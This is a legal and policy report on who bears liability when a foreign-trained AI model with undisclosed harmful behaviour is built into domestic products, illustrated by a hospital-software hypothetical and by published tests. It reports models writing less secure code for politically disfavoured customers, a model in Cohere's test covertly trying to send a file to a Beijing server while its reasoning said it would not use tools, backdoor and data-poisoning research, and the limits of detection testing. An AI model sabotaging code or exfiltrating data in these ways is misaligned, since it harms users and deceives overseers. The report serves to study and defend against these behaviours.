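# Importer liability for foreign AI models with undisclosed dangerous behaviours

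## What an importer is in law, and when a firm imports an AI model

In product law, an importer is the person who first places a foreign maker's product on the home market. Importers have more legal duties than ordinary shops, for practical reasons. Someone whose house burns down because of a badly wired kettle may have a good claim against the factory. But if the factory is on another continent, the claimant has to identify it, persuade a court at home that it has jurisdiction over a company with no presence there, and then ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Regulators cannot walk into a foreign plant and can rarely collect a fine from one. The importer has an address and a bank account in the home country. It also chose the supplier and, before paying, could have asked for test results or a promise to cover claims, which the kettle's buyer could not do.

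In Europe, the 1985 Product Liability Directive made businesses that import a product into what is now the EU liable for its defects as though they had made it. The directive that replaces it, adopted in 2024, still lets victims claim from importers. In the US, state courts traditionally let a victim claim from any commercial seller in the supply chain, including importers. Many states now exempt sellers who did nothing wrong, though often not when the court has no jurisdiction over the manufacturer. The federal statute on consumer product safety defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who imports a product.

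Companies now build products on AI models trained abroad, and when the model is supplied as a file of numbers or an online service, it is much less clear than with physical goods who, if anyone, has the importer's role. The problem is most serious when the model has a hidden behaviour, meaning a harmful tendency that its documents do not disclose and ordinary tests do not show.

### Firm A, Firm B and the patient

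Suppose that Firm A, in Germany, downloads a coding model from a developer outside the EU. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters (the weights). Firm A fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of its own examples), renames it and sells it as a coding assistant. Firm B subscribes to the assistant and uses it to write software for hospitals. Nobody at either firm knows that the model writes slightly weaker code in some situations. Some of this weaker code ends up in the part of the hospital software that checks who may edit a patient's record. An intruder uses the weakness to alter a dosage, and the patient is hurt.

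A lawyer might call any of three things the product. The first is the AI model, the trained network, which does nothing for a user until someone builds it into software. The second is Firm A's assistant, which is an AI system, meaning a working product or service that contains one or more models. The third is the hospital software, which may well contain no AI at all. A model wrote some of its code but is not part of it. So the patient was hurt by ordinary software with a security hole, and the foreign model is two steps removed from that software.

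Several parties in the story have more than one role. The foreign organisation that trained the model is its developer, which product law traditionally calls its maker. Firm A is an integrator, a firm that builds someone else's model into its own product or service. Under the EU's AI Act, Firm A is also the provider of the assistant, because a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Firm B is a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and also the maker of the hospital software. A reseller that sold Firm A's assistant on to Firm B unchanged would be a distributor, a later seller that is neither maker nor importer. European law generally lets the victim claim from a distributor only if the distributor fails to identify its supplier.

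Terminology varies across the literature. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the intermediate firm that adapts the model the "deployer", and complain in a footnote that the AI Act uses that word for what they would call the user.

Firm A brought the model into the EU, but the term "importer" fits it less well than one would expect. Product law has long treated a business that puts its own name on someone else's goods as if it were the maker, and Firm A renamed everything. The patient is no worse off, since a maker's liability is at least as heavy as an importer's. But the importer rules, read literally, fit a firm that passes on a foreign model under its original name better than one that disguises where the model came from.

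The kind of liability determines what the patient has to prove. Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Strict liability is a duty to compensate for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, so the patient only has to show a defect, an injury and the link between them. With a badly wired kettle, the two often lead to the same result, because a careful firm would have noticed the wiring. The results can differ when a model has a hidden behaviour, because Firm A may have run every test a sensible firm would run and found nothing wrong. A negligence claim against it would then probably fail, but a strict liability claim may still succeed unless the firm can use the development-risk defence. Some countries allow this defence where nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

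### How a foreign model arrives, and who controls it afterwards

Firm A downloaded its model, but it could have got the same capability through the developer's online service. Firm A's software would then send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, while the weights would stay with the developer. The developer would keep nearly all the control. It could correct a fault for every customer at once, but it could also change the model overnight, leaving Firm A selling something different from what it tested. Firm A would control only its instructions to the model, the filters around it, and the decision to stop using it. It is hard to identify an importer in the ordinary sense in this arrangement, because the foreign developer supplies its customers directly.

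A domestic cloud host runs the model on its own machines and rents out access. If the model is open-weight, the host needs no continuing relationship with the developer. The host decides which version to offer and when to withdraw it, and the developer cannot shut it off. Some hosts also offer closed models under licence, and the contract may then give the developer a say in these decisions. Of the candidates, the cloud host looks most like a traditional importer because it is within reach of the courts and offers a foreign maker's product under the maker's name.

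Firm A's actual route is to download the weights, alter them and rename the result. After that, nobody upstream has any control over the model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a downloaded model can stay in use even if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions. But if a hazard comes to light, the developer cannot disable the copies and may have no list of who holds them.

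The downloading firm has complete control of the file but may know very little about what is in it. Reed and colleagues describe this split in AI supply chains generally. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how others will use them, while the firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, but work where the harm occurs. They conclude that putting the whole regulatory burden on any one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They are writing about regulators, with banks and online platforms in mind, and their point applies only partly to compensation. An importer of kettles usually knows little about the wiring either, but the law still holds it liable, for the reasons of reach and bargaining power given above. It is much more doubtful that Firm A has comparable bargaining power over a developer it has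 never paid or spoken to.

Firms combine these routes. Airbnb, the short-term rental company, runs its own customised versions of a Chinese model on the infrastructure of service providers in the United States, so it both downloads a model and uses a domestic host.

### How common this is

That detail about Airbnb comes from a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. The report is the best public account so far of what individual companies do. Its foreword says a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin, which describes Firm A's conduct almost exactly.

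The committees looked at three companies. Airbnb uses versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese developers. It had put into use 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it $5,000 or more to run. One of those models is part of a larger system and could take six months to replace, but DoorDash said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. IANS notes that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely firms use these models. Neither company had a purchase contract in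 which it could have asked for a warranty.

Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, is the closest real counterpart to Firm A. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and sold Composer 2 under its own name. According to the committees, the public learned of the Moonshot base model only after an independent developer identified it.

The report is a political document. The two Republican chairmen who issued it want a national programme to build American alternatives, and they present Chinese models as a repeat of the Huawei affair, in which Congress paid to remove Chinese equipment from American phone networks. The facts about Airbnb and DoorDash are more reliable than this framing because they come from the companies' own documents, briefings and written answers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*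 (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies broke a law. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which is close to the failure in the hospital example. The report's 12 recommendations, as listed in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

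Three companies are too few to show how common this is, so one has to rely on download counts, which are plentiful but not very good. Most come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there and counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of how many products use a model, though. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own machines is counted only once. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find that their other usage data show the same trend.

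The committees' figure of 41 per cent for Chinese models' share of downloads over the preceding year matches the one Hugging Face (2026) published in March, so it probably covers the year to early 2026, not the year to November. A Stanford analysis that The Decoder reported gave Chinese developers only 17.1 per cent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers 15.8 per cent. The two figures for Chinese models cover different periods and may be based on different methods.

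Derivatives, which are models made by altering an earlier one, are closer to the legal question, because making one is what Firm A did. Counts of them vary widely. Hugging Face put the derivatives of Qwen at more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its autumn report gives more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a news summary from the Chinese portal Phoenix. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, in a statement to Fortune (2026). The counts differ partly because nobody keeps an authoritative record of model lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model descends. Lambert and Brand, for instance, rely on a label on the model's page that names its parent. A firm that wants to hide the parent can leave the label off, and a proprietary model like Composer 2, which its owner has no reason to upload, would not appear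 in these counts. The number of renamed foreign models in commercial products is therefore unknown, and the public figures omit the cases that matter most for liability.

Hugging Face's March report also found that developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022. Many of them take a well-known model, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware or adapt it in some other way, and post the result. A firm that downloads such a copy gets it from an intermediary, quite possibly one known only by a username, rather than from the original developer. If the intermediary introduced the hidden behaviour, a victim would gain nothing by suing the original developer, even if a court could reach it.

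### Foreign to whom

EU importer rules apply to products from any third country, meaning any country outside the Union. The American debate is about China, but under EU rules a model from California is as foreign as one from Hangzhou. A German firm that builds on Meta's Llama is in the same position as an American firm that builds on Qwen.

Most countries are in Germany's position. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* that, of 1,845 models South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 per cent were built on Chinese models and 35.9 per cent on American ones. Ma writes for the Chinese state-run Global Times, but the count comes from a South Korean think tank, Rockbridge Network Korea. Developers now seldom build on European models. In January 2024, European models, chiefly those of the French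 company Mistral, were the base for 58 per cent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked worldwide. By February 2026 the European share was 4 per cent, and all the other derivatives were built on Chinese or American models.

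## Hidden behaviours found in AI models and how well a buyer can detect them

The coding model in the hospital example writes slightly weaker code in some situations, and nobody at Firm A knows it. Between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies published tests in which real Chinese coding models behaved in roughly this way. Each company sells something related to the problem, and none showed that anyone intended the behaviour. Their tests are nevertheless the best public evidence of what a hidden behaviour looks like in a model that firms use.

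### Where a hidden behaviour can come from

A developer can plant a hidden behaviour on purpose by training the model to behave normally until a trigger (a word, topic or situation) switches the behaviour on. Researchers make such models, called "sleeper agents", in laboratories to study them. None of the three companies found proof that a commercial developer had made one.

An outsider can plant a behaviour without access to the developer's computers by tampering with training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Developers train models on large amounts of web text and on datasets that other people compiled, and doctored examples in that material can teach a model something its developer did not choose. Data poisoning can also happen later in the supply chain. If Firm A fine-tunes its model on a dataset it found online, and somebody has tampered with that dataset, the hazard arises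 in Germany and the foreign developer has nothing to do with it. The patient would not be able to tell at which stage the behaviour was introduced, and Firm A might not be able to either.

Some hidden behaviours are unplanned by-products of training. Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. For instance, some models fine-tuned on insecure code give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version that is particularly hard for a buyer to detect. In the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 looked normal in ordinary tests after fine-tuning on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples, even when much of the mixture was insecure code. But both gave harmful answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions a firm gives a model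 before any user types anything) was about coding.

Finally, a developer may know about a behaviour and not disclose it. Gizmodo reported on complaints that Claude Code, the American company Anthropic's coding tool, appeared to covertly flag users in China based on clues such as their time zone. That mechanism was in the software around the model, not in the weights, but a customer who built on the tool would have had no more warning of it than of a behaviour in the weights.

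A single model can have behaviours with different origins. A developer might deliberately train a model to avoid certain political subjects, leave this out of the documents, and not realise that the same training also makes the model write worse code when those subjects come up. The developer would have concealed the avoidance but not the weaker code.

A developer's fault depends heavily on how the hidden behaviour originated. A developer that planted a hazard has done something close to sabotage, and American courts can add punitive damages for such conduct. If an outsider poisoned the data, a court would ask how carefully the developer chose and checked it. If the behaviour was a by-product, the parties would argue about whether the developer tested enough. A developer that kept quiet about a known problem has the weakest excuse of those that planted nothing, because giving a warning takes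 almost no effort. Firm A did none of these things, so its fault depends on what it could have found out by testing or asking.

The patient's injury is the same however the weakness got into the weights, and under strict liability the patient need not prove its origin. The origin would matter to the patient mainly where the one solvent defendant is liable only if it was careless.

### Weaker code for some customers

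CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the earliest of the three tests. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. It ran the raw weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. The researchers used a system prompt that described the model as a coding assistant and added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the phrase and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

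With no phrase added, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the added phrase said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike also tested two Western open models and a smaller model trained on R1's output for comparison, and the smaller model often showed a larger effect than R1.

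In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community group. The application worked and had a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page. Each time the researchers repeated the request, the result had severe flaws. The control, a fan site for a football club, had milder flaws.

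Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen is a large US government contractor. In May 2026 its testers gave the models eight tasks, four to write new programs and four to audit or modify existing ones. They used 27 descriptions of the customer, including neutral ones such as a local restaurant, and repeated key tests up to 15 times. When the customer was the US government, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 130 per cent higher than when no customer was named. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by much less, one by 20 per cent and the other by 5 per cent. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent, meaning that its code became safer.

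These percentages rest on small samples. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but, because of refusals, scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and many customers. Neither document gives a margin of error or a significance test, and a rise of 5 per cent on samples of this size may well be noise. Refusals could also distort the comparison, because a model that refuses harder tasks for one customer and easier tasks for another would be scored on a different mix of work for each.

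The testers also used pairs of requests that differed only in whether the target was China or Russia. This was a sensible control, since a model that merely avoided government work should treat the two alike. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. But a chart there shows average refusal rates of at most 80 per cent for requests about China, so that claim must be overstated.

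*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes the study with the strictest measure of a flaw. It was run by Hirundo, which evaluates open-weight models for other firms and alters them to remove unwanted behaviour. Hirundo had a compact version of Qwen3-Coder write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer's name. The service lets users register, log in and store a private secret. The model wrote 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese defence contractor, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for a neutral customer. CrowdStrike had used another language model to grade the code, whereas Hirundo ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked.

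Luria's summary gives relative figures. It says, for example, that apps for the US contractor were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than apps for the Chinese one. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, reports the underlying rates as 70 per cent and 59 per cent. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives the same two rates and also reports that nearly half of the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everybody's secrets, against about a third for the neutral customer. Telling the model to write secure code did not help. With that instruction, 74 per cent of the US contractor's apps were hackable, against 59 per cent of the neutral customer's.

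Uren points out that even the better result is poor. A model whose code fails more than half the time for its most favoured customer needs other checks around it, with or without a hidden behaviour. The high failure rate also complicates any argument about causation. On Hirundo's figures, of every 70 hackable apps that the model writes for the US contractor, about 59 would have been hackable if the customer had been Chinese. The chance that the hidden behaviour accounts for any particular hackable app is therefore only about 16 per cent (11 in 70). This may not matter to a victim, since insecure hospital software is defective whatever the cause. But if Firm B, or Firm A after it, tried to recover its money from the developer over the undisclosed bias, it would have trouble showing that the bias was to blame.

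### Other explanations, and the question of intent

All three companies gain if buyers worry about Chinese models. CrowdStrike sells security software, and Hirundo sells the repair. Booz Allen calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure, and says in the same report that it has invested in the expertise needed to evaluate foreign models. The companies chose what to test and which results to put first, though their commercial interests don't make the measurements wrong.

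CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts leave more room for chance than the total suggests, because they come to only 250 for each of the 121 versions of the phrase. If the baseline group was the same size, a gap as large as that between 19 and 27.2 per cent would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Across 121 versions, three or four gaps of that size, in either direction, would be unsurprising even in a model with no bias. CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. Pure chance is less plausible, however, because the significant results involved Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, subjects that anyone familiar with Chinese censorship would have predicted.

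CrowdStrike checked its grader, a language model, against a person's scores for 85 of the answers. The grader identified vulnerable code correctly 91 per cent of the time, and an error rate of 9 per cent is about as large as the gap in question. Errors spread evenly across customers would not bias the comparison, but a grader that marks down code mentioning Tibet would produce the same result as a coding model that writes worse code for Tibet. CrowdStrike does not break the errors down by customer.

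Hirundo avoided this problem by using working attacks, but it tested only one model on one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11. Its three headline results also use different comparisons: the US contractor against the Chinese one, the Hong Kong group against the neutral customer, and the US contractor against the neutral customer with a security instruction added. Each gap is unlikely to be due to chance, according to Hirundo's own tests. But a researcher who can choose among several customers and two kinds of flaw will find striking gaps more easily than one who fixed a single comparison beforehand.

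Small changes of wording may affect code for reasons unconnected with politics. *The Language of Security* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicit security requirements in a prompt measurably reduced insecure code, and tests whether the grammar of a request also matters. The phrase "defence contractor" could lead a model to draw on different training examples than "football fan club" does, whichever country the contractor is in. Hirundo's comparison of American and Chinese contractors answers most of this objection. However, its altered model still showed one significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral customer, which the company attributes to the type of organisation rather than the country.

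None of the studies shows that a developer intended the behaviour it found. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It favours the explanation that the insecure code is a by-product of training R1 to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to respect "core socialist values". That training may have led the model to associate certain names with bad things in general. Booz Allen writes that it has no proof of intentional flaws, and Hirundo concedes in an appendix that its study cannot tell whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

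Booz Allen found that Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive work, as the other Chinese models did, but its code for the US government was no worse than its code for anyone else. Weaker code is therefore not an inevitable by-product of political training. A developer whose model has this problem could perhaps have avoided it, which would be relevant in a negligence case.

By 1 November 2026 no outside group had published a replication of Hirundo's results, and Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded to them. Schneier (2026), in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, called the research interesting and asked for more detail on how Hirundo had removed the bias. Luria presents the study as the first proof that the weakness is in the weights, but CrowdStrike had also run its model's bare weights with no outside filter, which leaves few places other than the weights where the behaviour could originate. Three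 teams using different methods found differences in the same direction, which is the best support for a real effect. Booz Allen and Hirundo both found a difference in Qwen3-Coder, but their measures are too dissimilar to show whether they agree on its size.

The same mechanism can occur in models from any country, though Chinese models have received most of the attention. A podcast summary by Qureshi describes work by Owain Evans of Truthful AI on whether models favour their makers. When asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Anthropic's Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned perhaps investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A German firm that built an investment adviser on Claude would import that bias from California.

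### How many tests it takes

A behaviour can matter even if it is very rare. While testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model in a sealed environment, the Canadian developer Cohere asked it for a rule to detect malicious downloads. According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), the model inspected the machine it was running on and then tried to send a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere, which published the finding in October 2026, saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but calculated that a service handling ten million actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts.

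*Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) collects the objections that critics soon raised to Cohere's interpretation. The task involved a command for transferring files, and the model may simply have tried a related command. The file contained no customer data. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba for customers, had not published the same test for other companies' models. When VentureBeat, which published Franzen's article, contacted the server address, it got an error indicating that the storage location did not exist. Cohere accepts that the behaviour may be a harmless leftover from training. It released a record of the model's steps and a script so that others could check, but when its own researchers repeated the prompt, the model wrote the rule as asked, so a buyer who saw such behaviour once might never see it again.

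Suppose that one in every 10,000 prompts a tester might think of contains a trigger, and that the tester tries 1,000 at random. The chance of missing the trigger is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90.5 per cent. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger at least once, and 300,000 or more for something as rare as the Cohere behaviour.

Meeting the trigger is only enough if the result is unmistakable, like an attempted connection to Beijing. The weak code in the three studies was nothing of the kind, since the models often wrote bad code without any trigger. One hackable app tells the tester nothing, and only a comparison of rates can reveal the bias. Take Hirundo's 59 and 70 per cent. The usual formula gives the number of trials per group that a tester needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the ordinary 5 per cent significance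 level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.59)² ≈ 293

Hirundo's groups of 190 were smaller than this. If the true rates match those it measured, a repeat of its experiment at the same size would show a significant gap only about 62 per cent of the time, so one failed replication would be weak evidence against its result.

About 290 trials per group is not many, but the figure assumes the tester already suspects the right trigger. If the tester used random prompts and one in 10,000 contained the trigger, collecting 293 triggered answers would take about 2.9 million prompts, and the tester would still not know which answers belonged in the triggered group. Testing guessed triggers takes far fewer prompts, and CrowdStrike acknowledges that it looked for political biases partly because they were easy to anticipate. But each added guess makes a false positive more likely,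 so a tester with 121 candidate triggers has to set a stricter standard for each, which raises the requirement to roughly 710 trials per trigger, or 86,000 in all.

Booz Allen reports that most corporate buyers run each acceptance test once, which is weak evidence about a model whose answers vary between attempts. It also found that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws in the code. In three of the five models, it could read the reasoning the model writes before its answer, and this sometimes showed a content rule at work when the answer looked like ordinary cooperation. For example, MiniMax M2.5 once cited a rule against military work in its reasoning and then wrote the program anyway, with more errors than usual. Reading the reasoning takes a buyer little effort where the model exposes it, but Cohere's case shows that it is not reliable, because there the reasoning had stated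 that the model would not use its tools.

### Looking inside the model and its training data

A firm that has downloaded the weights can also examine the network directly. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, describes the best-known exercise of this kind. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to look for anything worrying. The three teams that could study the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

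Four teams and one model provide limited evidence, and the teams had been told to look for a problem, which a buyer would not have been. None of the teams was in Firm A's position of having the weights but not the training data. Developers of open-weight models usually do not release their training data. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considers this the root of the problem because, without the data, nobody can prove that a model will not add backdoors to the code it writes.

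Inspecting the training data might not reveal a hidden behaviour either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean examples in training. One experiment used a harmless behaviour, answering in German whenever a prompt contained a particular name. A small Qwen model trained only on the poisoned examples never did this. When trained on the same examples plus clean ones, it answered in German to up to 72 per cent of prompts with the name and to none without it. The training data contained no German, so someone who read all of it would have seen nothing odd.

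They obtained a similar result with a harmful trait. Under one system prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time when they trained it on the suspect data alone, and 15.7 per cent when they added clean data. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed the same. An auditor who tests a suspicious dataset by itself can therefore be right that it does nothing, but wrong about a model that a developer trains on it together with other data.

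Clarke and colleagues mixed both kinds of data in a single round of training and worked with small models, so their experiments do not show that Firm A could switch on a dormant behaviour in a downloaded model by fine-tuning it on clean examples. But the experiments do weaken any assurance that rests on a supplier having checked each of its datasets separately.

### What different buyers could find

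A small firm can afford to test a suspicion someone else has published. Testing two groups of about 290 apps is a modest job for an automated system, and BaxBench is free to use. So is Petri, a tool described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. A small firm would probably benefit most from testing the phrases its own customers will use. If Firm A expects to sell to companies that write hospital software, it can check whether naming a hospital changes the code the model writes. It could not carry out an open-ended search for triggers, and it would very probably miss a behaviour as rare as the one Cohere saw.

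A large firm can do much more. Testing 121 candidate triggers takes 86,000 trials, slightly more than the roughly 80,000 exchanges a day that the House committees reported for Airbnb's assistant. A large firm's records of real use are larger than any test, so they will contain repeated instances of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 actions, though somebody must be looking for the right thing to notice them. The firm can also employ people to examine the weights. It has a good chance of finding a trigger that a well-informed person would think of, such as a political topic or a type of customer. But informed guessing does not help if somebody planted the behaviour and chose an arbitrary trigger, and the firm would then have to rely on examining the weights or on luck.

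A state evaluator could run the same tests and also combine reports from many firms, which matters when each firm has seen a strange event only once. It may have intelligence about who tampered with a model, which no test of the model can reveal. It can also order companies within its jurisdiction to hand over documents, which can reveal a behaviour that the developer knows about but has not disclosed much faster than testing can. But an imported model's developer and training data are usually outside that jurisdiction. A state evaluator could therefore confirm many hidden behaviours that a small firm would miss, but it could not certify that a foreign model has none.

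## Who was held responsible when imported goods were secretly contaminated

Importers of ordinary goods have, like Firm A, bought something that passed the usual tests, sold it on, and later found out that it was dangerous. Four cases from the past twenty years show who recalled the goods and, in most of them, who paid. They involved melamine in pet food, a cheap imitation of the blood thinner heparin, plasterboard that corroded house wiring, and a bacterial toxin in infant formula. The hazard came from China in all four, so they are poor evidence of how a maker elsewhere, such as in California, would behave.

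### Melamine in pet food, 2007

Pet-food makers use wheat gluten, the protein part of wheat, to hold chunks of meat together. It was in short supply in 2006, so Menu Foods, a Canadian company that made wet pet food for many other firms' brands, began buying it from ChemNutra, a small importer in Las Vegas. ChemNutra brought in more than 800 tonnes from China between November 2006 and February 2007, with invoices of nearly $850,000, according to *Business Owners Plead Guilty to Distributing Tainted Ingredient Used in Pet Food* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri, 2009). The "gluten" was really wheat flour containing melamine, a chemical used to make plastics, according to *Chief executive officers testify about recall of pet food* (American Veterinary Medical Association, 2007).

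Menu Foods required at least 75 per cent protein in the gluten it bought. Its chief executive explained to Congress that laboratories usually estimate protein by measuring the nitrogen in a sample and multiplying by a constant (Henderson (2007), in *Written Statement of Paul K. Henderson*). Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by weight and the constant is about six, so each gram of melamine registers as roughly four grams of protein. Every shipment came with a certificate stating that the gluten met Menu's specification. ChemNutra told the U.S. House of Representatives that it had looked at samples and the supplier's quality certifications but required tests only for risks identified in advance, which did not include melamine.

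The first sign of trouble came in late February 2007, when two owners complained to Menu Foods about sick cats. On 6 March, a company that ran taste tests for Menu reported that cats on one of its panels had died. Menu stopped using ChemNutra's gluten. According to ChemNutra, Menu at first said that its water-absorption requirements had changed, and mentioned an investigation only two days later. Outside laboratories tested for heavy metals, antifreeze, pesticides and mould toxins, and found none. A New York State laboratory reported rat poison, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not confirm it. On 30 March, the FDA announced that the contaminant was melamine. Henderson told Congress that researchers had to develop a test first because no established one existed. FDA field laboratories then found melamine in more than 130 of about 210 samples.

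Menu Foods began its recall on 16 March, before anyone had announced what the contaminant was. It widened the recall twice in April, the second time because part of a load had gone from its Kansas plant to its Canadian one. Twelve manufacturers eventually recalled about 180 brands, or more than 60 million cans and pouches, according to *In Re Pet Food Products Liability Litigation* (Scirica, 2010). Owners' reports to the FDA suggested that about 1,950 cats and 2,200 dogs had died, but these figures are estimates because no national system tracks pet deaths.

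Owners filed more than 100 class actions. In May 2008 the defendants agreed to a fund of $24 million, on top of about $8 million that some of them or their insurers had already paid. Objectors appealed, and the appeal court sent one part of the settlement back in December 2010. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey approved the settlement again in April 2011. By then there were 24,365 payable claims and enough money to cover 44 to 49 per cent of their value. Shaw (2011), in *Settlement from lawsuit yields less than satisfactory result for claimants*, reported in October that the money had been paid out, about four and a half years after the recall. Menu Foods, its insurer and the other defendants financed the fund, according to dvm360's *Tentative settlement reached pet food lawsuits*, which adds that Menu put its recall costs at $53.8 million. Menu also sued ChemNutra for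 supplying gluten that did not meet its specification.

Prosecutors charged ChemNutra and its owners, Sally and Stephen Miller, in 2008. Under the *Plea Agreement* (2009) filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, each pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, distributing adulterated food and distributing misbranded food. Veterinary Practice News' *ChemNutra Pleads Guilty To Two Of 27 Charges In Melamine Case* quotes a statement in which the defendants' lawyers called these "strict liability misdemeanors", meaning that guilt did not depend on what the Millers knew. According to All About Feed's *ChemNutra Inc pleads guilty to tainted wheat gluten*, the government did not accuse them of knowing about the melamine. The court gave the Millers three years' probation and imposed fines totalling $35,000, about 4 per cent of the value on the invoices. AVMA's *Judge sentences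 importers of melamine-contaminated ingredients* (2010) explains that the court ordered no further compensation because of the civil settlement.

The first rule changes came at the border, where the FDA detained all gluten from ChemNutra's supplier and, by the end of April 2007, all vegetable protein from China. In the settlement, the pet-food makers promised to test Chinese gluten and rice protein for melamine until 30 May 2009. Congress later required food importers to verify that their foreign suppliers' goods are safe.

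### Heparin, 2008

Heparin prevents blood clots, and millions of Americans receive it each year, many of them before surgery or kidney dialysis. It comes from pig intestines, often processed in small, unregistered workshops in China. Baxter Healthcare, the major American manufacturer, got its active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories, a Wisconsin company with a plant in Changzhou, China. Somewhere in this chain the heparin was mixed with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a synthetic compound that is nearly 100 times cheaper to make, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012). BioCentury's *Baxter says heparin contamination 'deliberate'* reports that Scientific Protein Laboratories told Congress someone had intentionally added it to the crude heparin.

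The compound behaves so much like heparin that the standard tests could not distinguish pure heparin from a mixture of the two. The tests came from the United States Pharmacopeia, a non-governmental body that sets both the required purity of drugs and the methods for measuring it. American drugs generally have to meet its standards, and a drug that fails them is adulterated by law.

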